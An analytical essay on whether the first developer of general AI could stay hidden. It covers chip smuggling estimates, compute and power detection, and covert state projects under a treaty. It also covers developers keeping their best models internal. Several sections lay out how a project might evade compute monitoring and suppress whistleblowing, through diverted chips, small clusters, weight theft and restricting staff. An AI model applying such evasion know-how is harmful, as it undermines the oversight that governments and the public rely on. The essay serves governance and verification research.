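# Could the First Developer of General AI Go Unnoticed? Secrecy, Racing and the Detection of Large Training Runs

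## What it means for a developer to go unnoticed

General AI means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at essentially all cognitive work. Several companies are openly trying to build one. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI laboratories, private labs in the United States believe they are close to superintelligence, which would far exceed human experts. Since at least 2014, writers have asked whether one company or state could build general AI before anyone else knew. The answer depends on how developers make such systems, who counts as "anyone else" and what counts as knowing.

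A frontier developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. To make a new model, the developer first buys or rents hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, called chips. The chips sit in a data centre, a warehouse-like building with heavy cooling and its own large power supply. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images and permits. The developer's staff gather text and other data and write the training software. Then they start a training run, the computation that produces or improves a model. In the first stage, the chips adjust the model's many billions of internal numbers until it predicts the data well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts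 tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to a good score.

Staff test the trained model and often use it on the company's own code and experiments before any customer sees it. This is called internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the developer's organisation before or without public release. The disclosure lag is the time between a developer first having a capability and outsiders learning of it.

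Compute means either computing capacity or the amount of calculation done with it. Engineers count calculation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

Here, a race means a competition in which developers both gain by being first and can go faster by taking less care. Two firms competing to be first are not racing in this sense if skipping safety tests would save them no time. Secrecy matters to a race because each developer decides how much care to take partly by guessing how far along the others are.

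### What a developer can hide, and from whom

People who worry about secret general AI can mean different things. Some imagine a covert project, in which a developer hides the effort itself, or its main facilities, from those who would object. Others imagine a famous company with a known address whose best system is far ahead of anything it has announced. A satellite might expose the covert project, but it would reveal very little about the famous company.

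A developer might hide that its project exists, what chips and buildings it has, how capable its systems are, or how safe they are, and it helps to consider these separately. Safety here covers what the developer knows about whether a system does what its makers intend and how it might fail. We separate it from capability because a developer may have good reason to boast about one and keep quiet about the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew similar distinctions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, each as a matter of degree, because they need not have the same effects.

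The audience matters as much as what is hidden. A developer might hide any of these four things from the public, rival companies, its own government or foreign intelligence services. That makes sixteen pairs of thing and audience, and "secret" has a definite meaning only for one pair at a time.

In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the discoveries were made in "recent months" and are withholding their methods and the exact dates. The companies themselves were not hidden, but for a period whose length outsiders cannot work out, the US government knew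 something about what their models could help people do that the public did not.

The case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is nearly the opposite, because it allegedly hid its hardware but was expected to release its model. In February 2026 a senior US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced, in possible violation of American export controls. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the release was expected as soon as the following week, after which anyone could test what the model could do. US officials expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips, which they thought were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed an earlier account that smugglers installed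 chips in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. The official declined to explain how the government knew, and the smuggling story rests on unnamed sources. If both accounts are right, the US government detected chips that DeepSeek had hidden from the public.

A developer can also withhold a model, or some of its abilities, without hiding that they exist. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and at first it let only trusted testers use the model's strongest abilities in that area (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

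A foreign rival can also know more about a developer's work than the developer's own citizens do. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts this for general AI. It argues that a company's leaders would hide the work from the public for fear of a backlash but would tell the White House, because a president who already knew would treat a whistleblower as a traitor rather than a source of alarming news. Chinese intelligence, it predicts, would probably find out anyway. The essay cites the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, which stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

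The evidence about foreign intelligence access to AI labs is fairly thin, though it points one way. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's founder, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major labs assume Chinese intelligence has already got in and could take what it really wanted. *America's Superintelligence Project* likewise describes frontier research as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly from the Chinese Communist Party. Security staff have reason to assume the worst, and their assumption is weaker evidence than a detected breach, but it would be rash to plan as if Chinese intelligence had no access.

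The table below gives rough judgements on the sixteen pairs for a well-known American frontier developer at the end of 2026. The right-hand column is the least certain.

| | The public | Rival companies | Its own government | Foreign intelligence services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Its chips and buildings | Large sites visible in satellite images and permits | As for the public, plus trade gossip | As for the public, plus whatever officials ask for | As for the public, plus spying |
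| How capable its best system is | Unknown until the developer announces it | Partly known, since staff change jobs and talk | Known as far as the developer reports it | Probably known to a service that tries hard |
| How safe that system is | Known only as far as the developer publishes | Mostly unknown | Known as far as the developer reports it | Probably within reach of the same spies |

A covert project would change the top two rows. The bottom two can hide a great deal even when the top two hide nothing.

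### Bostrom's question

The worry about an unnoticed leader goes back to the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he asked whether one project might pull so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

Whether a lead becomes decisive depends on its length and on the speed of progress. Bostrom estimated the gap between the first and second powers to acquire each of six strategic Cold War technologies. The gaps ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to about 60 months for missiles with several independently aimed warheads, with about 49 months for the atomic bomb. He also mentioned a lead that outsiders did not know existed. Academics discovered two central ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, and it later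 emerged that British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s.

A lead of even a few months might be dangerous, as an example from Bostrom shows. Suppose a project needs twelve months to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence. After nine months it reaches the "crossover", the point after which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do. A second project starts six months later and moves at the same speed. The leader finishes in month twelve, but the follower reaches its crossover only in month fifteen, so for three months a superintelligence faces a rival that has not begun its fastest progress. The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on progress speeding up sharply at the end. If progress were steady, a six-month lead would matter much less.

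Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought close to such a takeoff, and powerful states to try to steal, buy, seize or destroy projects abroad. But they can do this only to projects they know about. In the example, a government that learns of the leader in month three has nine months to act, while one that learns in month twelve has no time left.

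Whether governments would notice the winning project depends partly on its size, which Bostrom did not know. He thought it might need a very large research programme, but he could not exclude a lone hacker, and he thought a small team was more likely to supply the last step if most earlier progress had been published openly. He judged AI research hard to watch because it required "only a personal computer", and some of the theory only pen and paper. But capable researchers leave a trail of papers, degrees, conference talks and forum posts. An agency could follow the leader by watching the few best-resourced projects, but to stop all such work it would have to watch far more people. A project that was secret from the start could pose as ordinary software development, and only a skilled reader of its code could tell the difference.

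Bostrom also doubted that agencies would understand what they saw. Some breakthroughs come without warning. Hype or political controversy might make the subject disreputable, and industry might lobby against talk of danger. Political leaders might not act even on good intelligence. Before the Manhattan Project, the physicist Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Bostrom concluded that a total intelligence failure "cannot be ruled out", and that it was most likely if the breakthrough came soon, before the issue had become prominent.

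Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the premise that a small group could win. In a guest note published with the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. But in the discussion below the note, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast gains in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. The two disagreed mainly about how likely a sudden jump is.

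### From a small team to an industry

In 2020, the idea that a small team could build general AI was still plausible enough to raise a different worry, that many groups might become able to build unsafe general AI at about the same time. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, observed that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal also doubted that the large organisations could keep software secret from determined thieves. If Bergal was right, no leader could stay hidden or ahead for long. Bergal wrote that this outcome would be more likely if, for example, software rather than compute limits progress, or the compute available to individuals grows quickly.

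Compute has since become very important at the frontier. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The leading sites of mid-2024 had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips, and Epoch AI projected the equivalent of 1.4 million for the leading site of 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend a combined total of more than $720 billion on capital investment in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level.

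A total intelligence failure looks less likely now than it did in 2014, for two reasons. Bostrom thought that projects requiring a lot of physical capital would be easier to monitor, and gave human brain emulation as his example. Frontier AI now requires such capital too. The subject is also hardly taboo among officials. Rodriguez notes that Vice President JD Vance has read the AI Futures Project's scenario of a race to superintelligence.

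But Christiano's objection is also weaker than it was. A 10,000-fold gain turns a billion dollars' worth of effort into ten trillion. The four companies spend an average of $180 billion each, so a company spending that much would need only about a 56-fold gain to reach the same ten trillion. The comparison is crude, because no company spends all of that on one project, the world economy has grown since 2014, and the rivals are spending on the same scale. Even so, a surprise gain at a company of this size could be much smaller and still matter.

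Even though the industry is large, few people may know what its best systems can do. AI Futures Project expects that only a few teams, along with a company's leadership and security staff, would know the abilities of the newest ones. Bostrom's small group with a decisive insight may still exist, inside a company whose buildings anyone can see in satellite images.

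## Could a whole project be hidden?

The argument that nobody could hide a whole general AI project rests on the project's size. It goes roughly like this:

1. General AI needs at least as much compute as today's largest training runs.
2. That much compute takes scarce chips, a lot of power, large buildings and billions of dollars.
3. Outsiders can see chips, power, buildings and money on that scale.
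4. So outsiders would see the project.

Frontier compute is clearly large and expensive. The claim that outsiders can see all of it is weaker, and the claim that general AI will always need so much is weaker still.

### The size of a frontier project

Power is the simplest part to work out. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that a server with eight H100 chips draws 10,200 watts, and adds 10% for cooling and other overhead. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills 12,500 servers, so it draws about 128 megawatts for computing and 140 megawatts in total. The largest site in Epoch AI's 2026 ranking can draw about eight times as much for computing.

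As of July 2025, the largest training run that Berg and Ho knew of was for xAI's model Grok 3, at about 4×10²⁶ FLOP. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed would need about two months for a run that size. Training compute at the frontier had been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use around 3×10²⁷ FLOP, though this extrapolation could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

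A government willing to work in the open could go much further. Berg and Ho asked what the United States could build if it spent the same share of its economy on AI as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks, which today would be $122 billion to $244 billion a year. They estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s and complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 500 times the size of Grok 3's. They put its power needs at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. That estimate may be too low, since 27 million chips would draw about 38 gigawatts at the H100's rate. Berg and Ho reach the lower figure by assuming that chips become 40% more efficient each year, and apparently also that a chip running at 40% of its capacity draws only 40% of its full power.

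Nobody could hide a project of that size. It is less clear whether someone could hide a single cluster of 100,000 chips, partly because outsiders might have little time to notice it. Berg and Ho mention that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally count as very fast. Satellites and power-grid data might still reveal such a site, but only if somebody were looking during those months.

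### Chips that go missing

A few companies design nearly all AI chips and a few factories make them, so in principle someone could follow every chip from the factory to a data centre. The United States has had a reason to try since October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced chips to China, but it has lost track of a great many chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute, about 3% of the world's, and roughly as much as xAI had at the time.

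Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One was to add up the chips allegedly diverted from the legal supply chain outside China, using indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of them. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Press reports say that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Most of the allegations remain unproven.

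The researchers then adjusted the total down for claims that may be false and up for undetected smuggling. They guessed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Their median estimate was 530,000.

The other estimate is based on sales inside China, where it is legal to sell restricted chips and dealers look openly for customers. For 2024, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000). It made a similar calculation for 2025 and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. That came to a median of 700,000.

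The two medians are close, but this is only somewhat reassuring because both estimates depend on press reports and some of the same chips may appear in both. Epoch AI also combined them by averaging random draws from each, which, as it notes, raises the median and narrows the interval. The first estimate alone has a lower bound of 180,000, so 290,000 is not a firm minimum.

Earlier work produced lower numbers for a shorter period. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said in its announcement of their paper (2025) that this would be between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year. In the paper (CNAS, 2025), Grunewald and Fist also report 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online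 marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

Individual trade records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also identified purchases of at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, by Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. At the price in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth roughly $12 billion. The shipments and purchases C4ADS documented total about a thousandth of that, excluding Megaspeed, whose ownership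 it also investigated.

So smugglers have probably moved enough chips for several clusters of 100,000. But a covert project needs one organisation to hold the chips, and the smuggled ones seem to have gone to many buyers. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Large orders attract attention. When a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, its size triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia. A state could place many small orders through many fronts, though this would take longer and involve more people who might talk.

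The smuggling cases also show that detection can come too late. Epoch AI points out that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they also learn about earlier shipments. That helps prosecutors, but by then the chips in those shipments may have been running for a year or more, and a covert project might need only a few years.

### When less compute is enough

Even if outsiders could see every cluster above a certain size, a hidden project could succeed if a smaller cluster were enough to build general AI. The compute needed to reach any given level of capability falls over time.

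This happens mainly because researchers find better algorithms that reach the same capability with less computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates the improvement at about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 8,200 in two years and about 190 in five. Those 190 chips would fit in 24 servers and draw about 270 kilowatts, a five-hundredth of the original cluster's power, so nobody could find the project by looking for large buildings.

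This may exaggerate the danger, because some improvements work only at large scale and do little for a small project. One reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, the fall from 100,000 chips to 190 would take much longer than five years.

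A hidden project that waits for other people's research to make general AI cheap will finish after those people do. To be first, it would have to make the advances itself and keep them secret, or everyone else would have to stop. People who want a treaty worry about the second possibility. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that once someone can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, states that don't trust each other can no longer make a workable agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers.

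Nobody knows how little compute general AI could require. A reader commenting on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, an AI Futures Project post about open questions in the scenario, assumes that running a human brain takes about one petaFLOP per second, or 10¹⁵ operations per second. One H100 can do nearly twice that, by the definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If the brain figure is right and someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a single chip might be enough to run a human-level mind. Training one quickly would take many more chips, since people need decades to become experts. Nobody has such an algorithm and the brain figure is very rough, but the comparison makes it hard to rule out a way to build general AI with much less compute.

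A project can also rely on training that somebody else has done. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability with much less compute. A thief who copies a model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, skips the training run and needs only enough chips to run the model. But a stolen model is no better than the original was on the day of the theft, so to get ahead, the thief would have to make faster progress than the victim from then on. That would be difficult with far fewer chips, unless the victim had paused.

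*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the scenario, estimates how much a covert project would gain from leaks during such a pause. The author assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute, the results of which are in the weights. If developers had to publish all their research, about 67% of the first half and 10% of the second would leak to the covert project, or 38% of all progress. (The table labels the 67% as progress "defended", but the total works only if it is the share that leaks.) If auditors isolated from the outside world checked the research and released redacted reports, 24% would leak. With the tightest secrecy, 7% would. These are one person's guesses, but they illustrate a trade-off, because publishing research helps outsiders see what known developers are doing but also helps anyone running a covert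 project.

### A covert state project in numbers

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed public attempt to work out what a hidden state project could do. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to move their AI chips into declared data centres, which they have reported to each other and opened to inspection. The group asks how much compute China could keep back and how far it would get with it.

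The group's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in the discussion below *Plan A*, puts the share at between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute with 80% confidence, and a median of roughly 0.5%. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both sides are competent, and that the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. In Alexander's summary, inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo likewise argues that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare.

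This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had already taken 3% of the world's compute to China by the end of 2025, because the world's stock of chips is growing very fast. The AI Futures Project expects about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates would then be only 0.3% of the total, even if they all still worked and belonged to the same project. The 200 million is itself a forecast, but not an extreme one. To reach it, the world's stock would have to slightly more than double each year from the roughly 22 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from the same group as the 200 million forecast, projected 2.25-fold growth a year.

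In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is tiny compared with 200 million but large by the standards of 2026. If all of them were H100s, they would draw about 700 megawatts. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, chips four years newer would need about a quarter of that, which one medium-sized power station could supply. Running its chips at 40% of their rated speed, the project could complete a training run of about 3×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That is about the size the extrapolation above gives for the largest runs of late 2026. If general AI needs no more compute than that, the covert project could train it.

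The AI Futures Project expects developing general AI to take more than one large training run. Developers also use compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and a project with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. The group's scenarios depend on what it calls an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Its best guess is that cutting research compute to a tenth would make this explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

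The compute gap in the scenario is much larger than tenfold. About half of the 200 million chips go to AI research, so the rest of the world has 100 million to the covert project's 500,000, or 200 times as many. We can extend the estimate by assuming that each further tenfold cut in compute slows research by the same factor of about 6. The slowdown is then the compute gap raised to the power 0.78, because 10^0.78 is about 6. For a gap of 200, that is 200^0.78, or about 60, so work that took everyone else a year would take the covert project about 60 years.

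The table shows how much this depends on the inputs. According to the same discussion, the 1.5 million in the middle row is the group's median for a secret project before accounting for detection. The last row compares the covert project with a single developer that has a fifth of the world's research compute. This may be a fairer comparison, since rival companies do not pool their chips.

| Comparison | Compute gap | Slowdown if 10 times less compute means 3.5 times slower | If 6 times slower | If 8 times slower |
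|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 hidden chips against 100 million | 200 | 18 | 62 | 120 |
| 1.5 million against 100 million | 67 | 10 | 26 | 44 |
| 500,000 against one developer's 20 million | 40 | 7 | 18 | 28 |

All of this is extrapolated from an estimate for one tenfold cut in compute, and nobody has tested whether the same ratio holds over more than two such cuts. The AI Futures Project's own forecast, which Alexander reports as "somewhere north of a decade", is much shorter than 60 years. A reader of *AI 2040* calculated from the scenario that the covert project reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The pause begins in 2030 and an open race would have reached superintelligence in 2031, so the covert project takes about 14 years to do roughly one year's work. The formula gives that slowdown for a compute gap of about 30 times. Leaked research could explain much of the difference from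 the 60-year figure, since the covert project would not have to discover everything itself.

The same reader asked why the covert project would need even ten years if nearly all the algorithms were public. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little. It added that legitimate developers in the scenario progress mainly by adding chips, partly because chips, unlike ideas, don't leak. This is reasonable, but it depends on regulators being able to hold back algorithmic research for a decade. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from another research group, also predicts that software progress, unlike hardware progress, will leak to covert projects. To limit this, it suggests better information security, algorithms that work only at large scale, and software fitted so closely to legitimate chips that it runs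 badly on others. If these measures failed, the covert project might need far less than 14 years.

Other considerations favour the detectors. Another reader understands that AI chips mostly break after about five years. A project that needed more than a decade would then have to replace all its chips at least twice, risking discovery each time. The theory in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is also less favourable to hidden projects than the AI Futures Project's estimate. Under this theory, the length of task that AI systems can complete grows half as fast if compute grows half as fast. At the extreme, it implies that a project whose stock of chips never grew would make no progress of its own. That conclusion is probably too strong for a project that can read other people's research, but it suggests that a covert project would need a steady supply of new chips as well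 as a large initial stock.

Despite the long delay, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on track to, at around 20%. But this risk exists only because the agreement holds everyone else back. If the known developers were going at full speed, a project with a two-hundredth of their compute would fall further behind every month. To close the gap through better algorithms alone, it would need a 200-fold improvement that nobody else had. At 3.5-fold a year, that is more than four years of the whole field's progress. A small secret team might have one brilliant idea, but it is unlikely to have enough of them to match that.

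### States, companies and small groups

A state has the best chance of hiding a project, because it can pay for one out of a secret budget, build it on guarded land and punish people who talk. Money is not an obstacle. In May 2026 the US government approved a secret $9 billion package to get advanced AI chips and infrastructure for agencies such as the NSA and the CIA, according to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026). If it all went on chips, $9 billion would buy about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Supermicro case, the same number as in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

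The summary gives little reason to think such a project could stay hidden, though. The package became public, and its purpose was to relieve a chip shortage that had forced the intelligence agencies to rely on Anthropic's models, even though the United States had the most AI compute of any country. If that is accurate, a secret American project ahead of the companies seems less likely, although another part of the government could still have had something better.

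China already has a large stock of chips that American officials cannot account for, and its government would not need to hide them from its own police. But it lacks compute on the scale of the leading American companies, so a secret Chinese project would start from behind. If it took chips from Chinese developers, it would also slow down the country's open projects. China would therefore have a much stronger reason to run a covert project under an agreement to slow down than in an open race.

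A small private group cannot afford half a million chips. But if the trend in algorithmic efficiency held down to small scales, 190 chips might match today's 100,000-chip run in five years, and they would cost about $3.4 million at current prices. Anyone monitoring power stations could miss such a group. The group would also be five years late, unless it had found a much more efficient algorithm before anyone else, or had stolen a model and found a way to improve it with little computing power. Both are possible, and a register of large data centres would miss them.

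A company would find it harder than a state to hide a whole frontier project. It would have to conceal billions of dollars of spending from its investors and auditors, and it would have no secret service to protect the site. It might also not own the chips. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so at least one other large company knows roughly how much each of them has. But a frontier developer has little reason to hide its chips, since everyone expects it to have hundreds of thousands of them.

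## Could a known developer hide its best system?

A frontier developer can keep its best system secret even if everyone can see its data centres. The disclosure lag is the time between when training first produces an ability and when the developer first tells anyone about it. Outsiders rarely learn when the ability first appeared. At best they find out when staff started using the model, which is somewhat later, so the published figures probably understate the lag. The release date doesn't show when the developer disclosed the ability either, because a developer can announce an ability months before it sells the model, or never sell the model.

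Writers define internal deployment differently. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, limit it to systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes counting any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining its core systems. Under that definition, a model on public sale can also be internally deployed. This matters for secrecy because a developer might get far more out of a model than its customers can, by running many more copies, giving it access to the company's code or removing its safety filters. Outsiders would then misjudge what the developer can do with the model, even though they were familiar with it.

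A developer may also not know about some of its system's abilities because nobody has tested for them. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), it is unclear whether companies assess their internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release.

### Kokotajlo's prediction

In the AI Futures Project essay on secret training, Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that general AI would exist for some months before the public heard of it. He starts from his 2025 guess that developers typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists.

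He then argues that general AI would be easier to keep secret than Dragonfly and Maven, two Google projects that became public after staff objected. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analyzed drone images for the Pentagon. Companies are likely to tighten their security and separate their teams from each other. General AI would also do much of the research itself, so fewer people would need to know about it.

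Finally, he thinks a company's leaders would want to keep the secret. They would fear the public backlash and competitors racing harder to catch up, and privately they might also fear being shut down. Meanwhile, they would be using the system to build stronger ones. So the argument assumes that leaders are both able and willing to keep quiet, and people have challenged both assumptions.

Many AI researchers expect developers to hold back some advanced systems, though perhaps not to keep them secret. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of whom worked or had worked at frontier companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on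 whether companies would release models that speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, for example that it would vary by company.

The sample was not random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to be interviewed. More importantly, "internal" generally meant that a company would not put the model on the market. The company could still announce the model or tell the government about it. The interviews are therefore better evidence that companies will withhold their best systems from the market than that nobody will know about them.

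### Would a company want to keep quiet?

The most common reason the interviewees gave for expecting release was money, which came up in 10 of the 25 transcripts. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year, which they do by showing investors growing revenue. A lab would find it hard to show growing revenue from a system it kept secret.

But the chips that serve customers cannot do research at the same time, and 10 transcripts mention this too. One former frontier researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If that is right, a developer would have to charge customers ten times the cost of the compute to make selling it as attractive as using it for research. The guess may be far too high, and saving on salaries doesn't bring in money to pay for chips. Still, a developer could sell a weaker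 model, distilled from the hidden one, and keep the original for research. A lab inside a large technology company has more freedom to withhold its best model, because it depends less on revenue from its models.

Competition could make a company either more or less likely to hide its best model. If a rival is about to release an equally good model, a company that holds back its own loses customers and gains little. Cheap models slightly behind the frontier can also do much of the work that expensive ones do, which lowers the value of a small secret lead. On the other hand, a model that speeds up AI research would also speed up competitors' research if they could buy access to it. Interviewees raised this worry in 12 transcripts, more than any other reason for keeping models internal. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, also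 expect this worry to make companies more reluctant to release such models.

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 is some evidence against the idea that leaders will be too afraid to talk. When the company released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model likely marked the onset of artificial general intelligence, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). OpenAI evidently thought the claim would do it more good than harm.

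The evidence is weaker than it looks because OpenAI and Kokotajlo set different standards for general AI. OpenAI defines general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Kokotajlo's definition requires matching the best human experts, which is much harder and would probably alarm people more. A company might boast about meeting OpenAI's standard but hide a system that met Kokotajlo's. An announcement on launch day also doesn't show how long the company had already had the model.

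### Could a company keep quiet?

Kokotajlo thinks a developer could hide its best system, but says he could be wrong if general AI has to learn from millions of interactions with customers, since its developer could not then train it in private. He doesn't expect this to be necessary. Even if it were, a developer might be able to collect the interactions with a weaker public model and use them to train the hidden one. That would fail if the hidden system could learn only from customers' reactions to its own behaviour.

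Staff are a bigger problem for a company that wants secrecy. Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, many of them move between companies, and they have more reason to tell someone about a development if it is momentous. Three interviewees mention such leaks, along with espionage and parallel discovery, as reasons no lab could keep an advantage for long.

Those who think the secret could hold reply that the workforce would change, since a few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI workers. Copies of a model don't take jobs at rival companies or talk to journalists, and the company can read everything they write and erase what they remember. It could also use AI to monitor the remaining employees and give each of them only the information their task requires.

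Even if an employee spoke out, people might not believe them, because "Our AI is massively speeding up research" sounds like the hype that companies and their staff already put out. To convince people, the employee would probably need the model's outputs, logs of its work or a good deal of internal correspondence, and these are what a security team guards most closely.

The strength of this reply depends on whether AI can replace most of a research staff. In October 2026 it could not yet do so at Google DeepMind, where people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). So each company probably still has hundreds or thousands of people who know what its frontier model can do. Kokotajlo's argument is about what happens once that number falls, which it could do quickly.

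### How long developers have held models back

In the longest documented case, which is also one of the oldest, OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since become shorter, citing GPT-5, which contractors tested for three weeks before its release. But they acknowledge in a note that three weeks is only how long the evaluation organisation METR had access. OpenAI may have had the model for much longer. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that Anthropic apparently used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before release, and that OpenAI apparently did the same with GPT-5.5, but it gives no durations.

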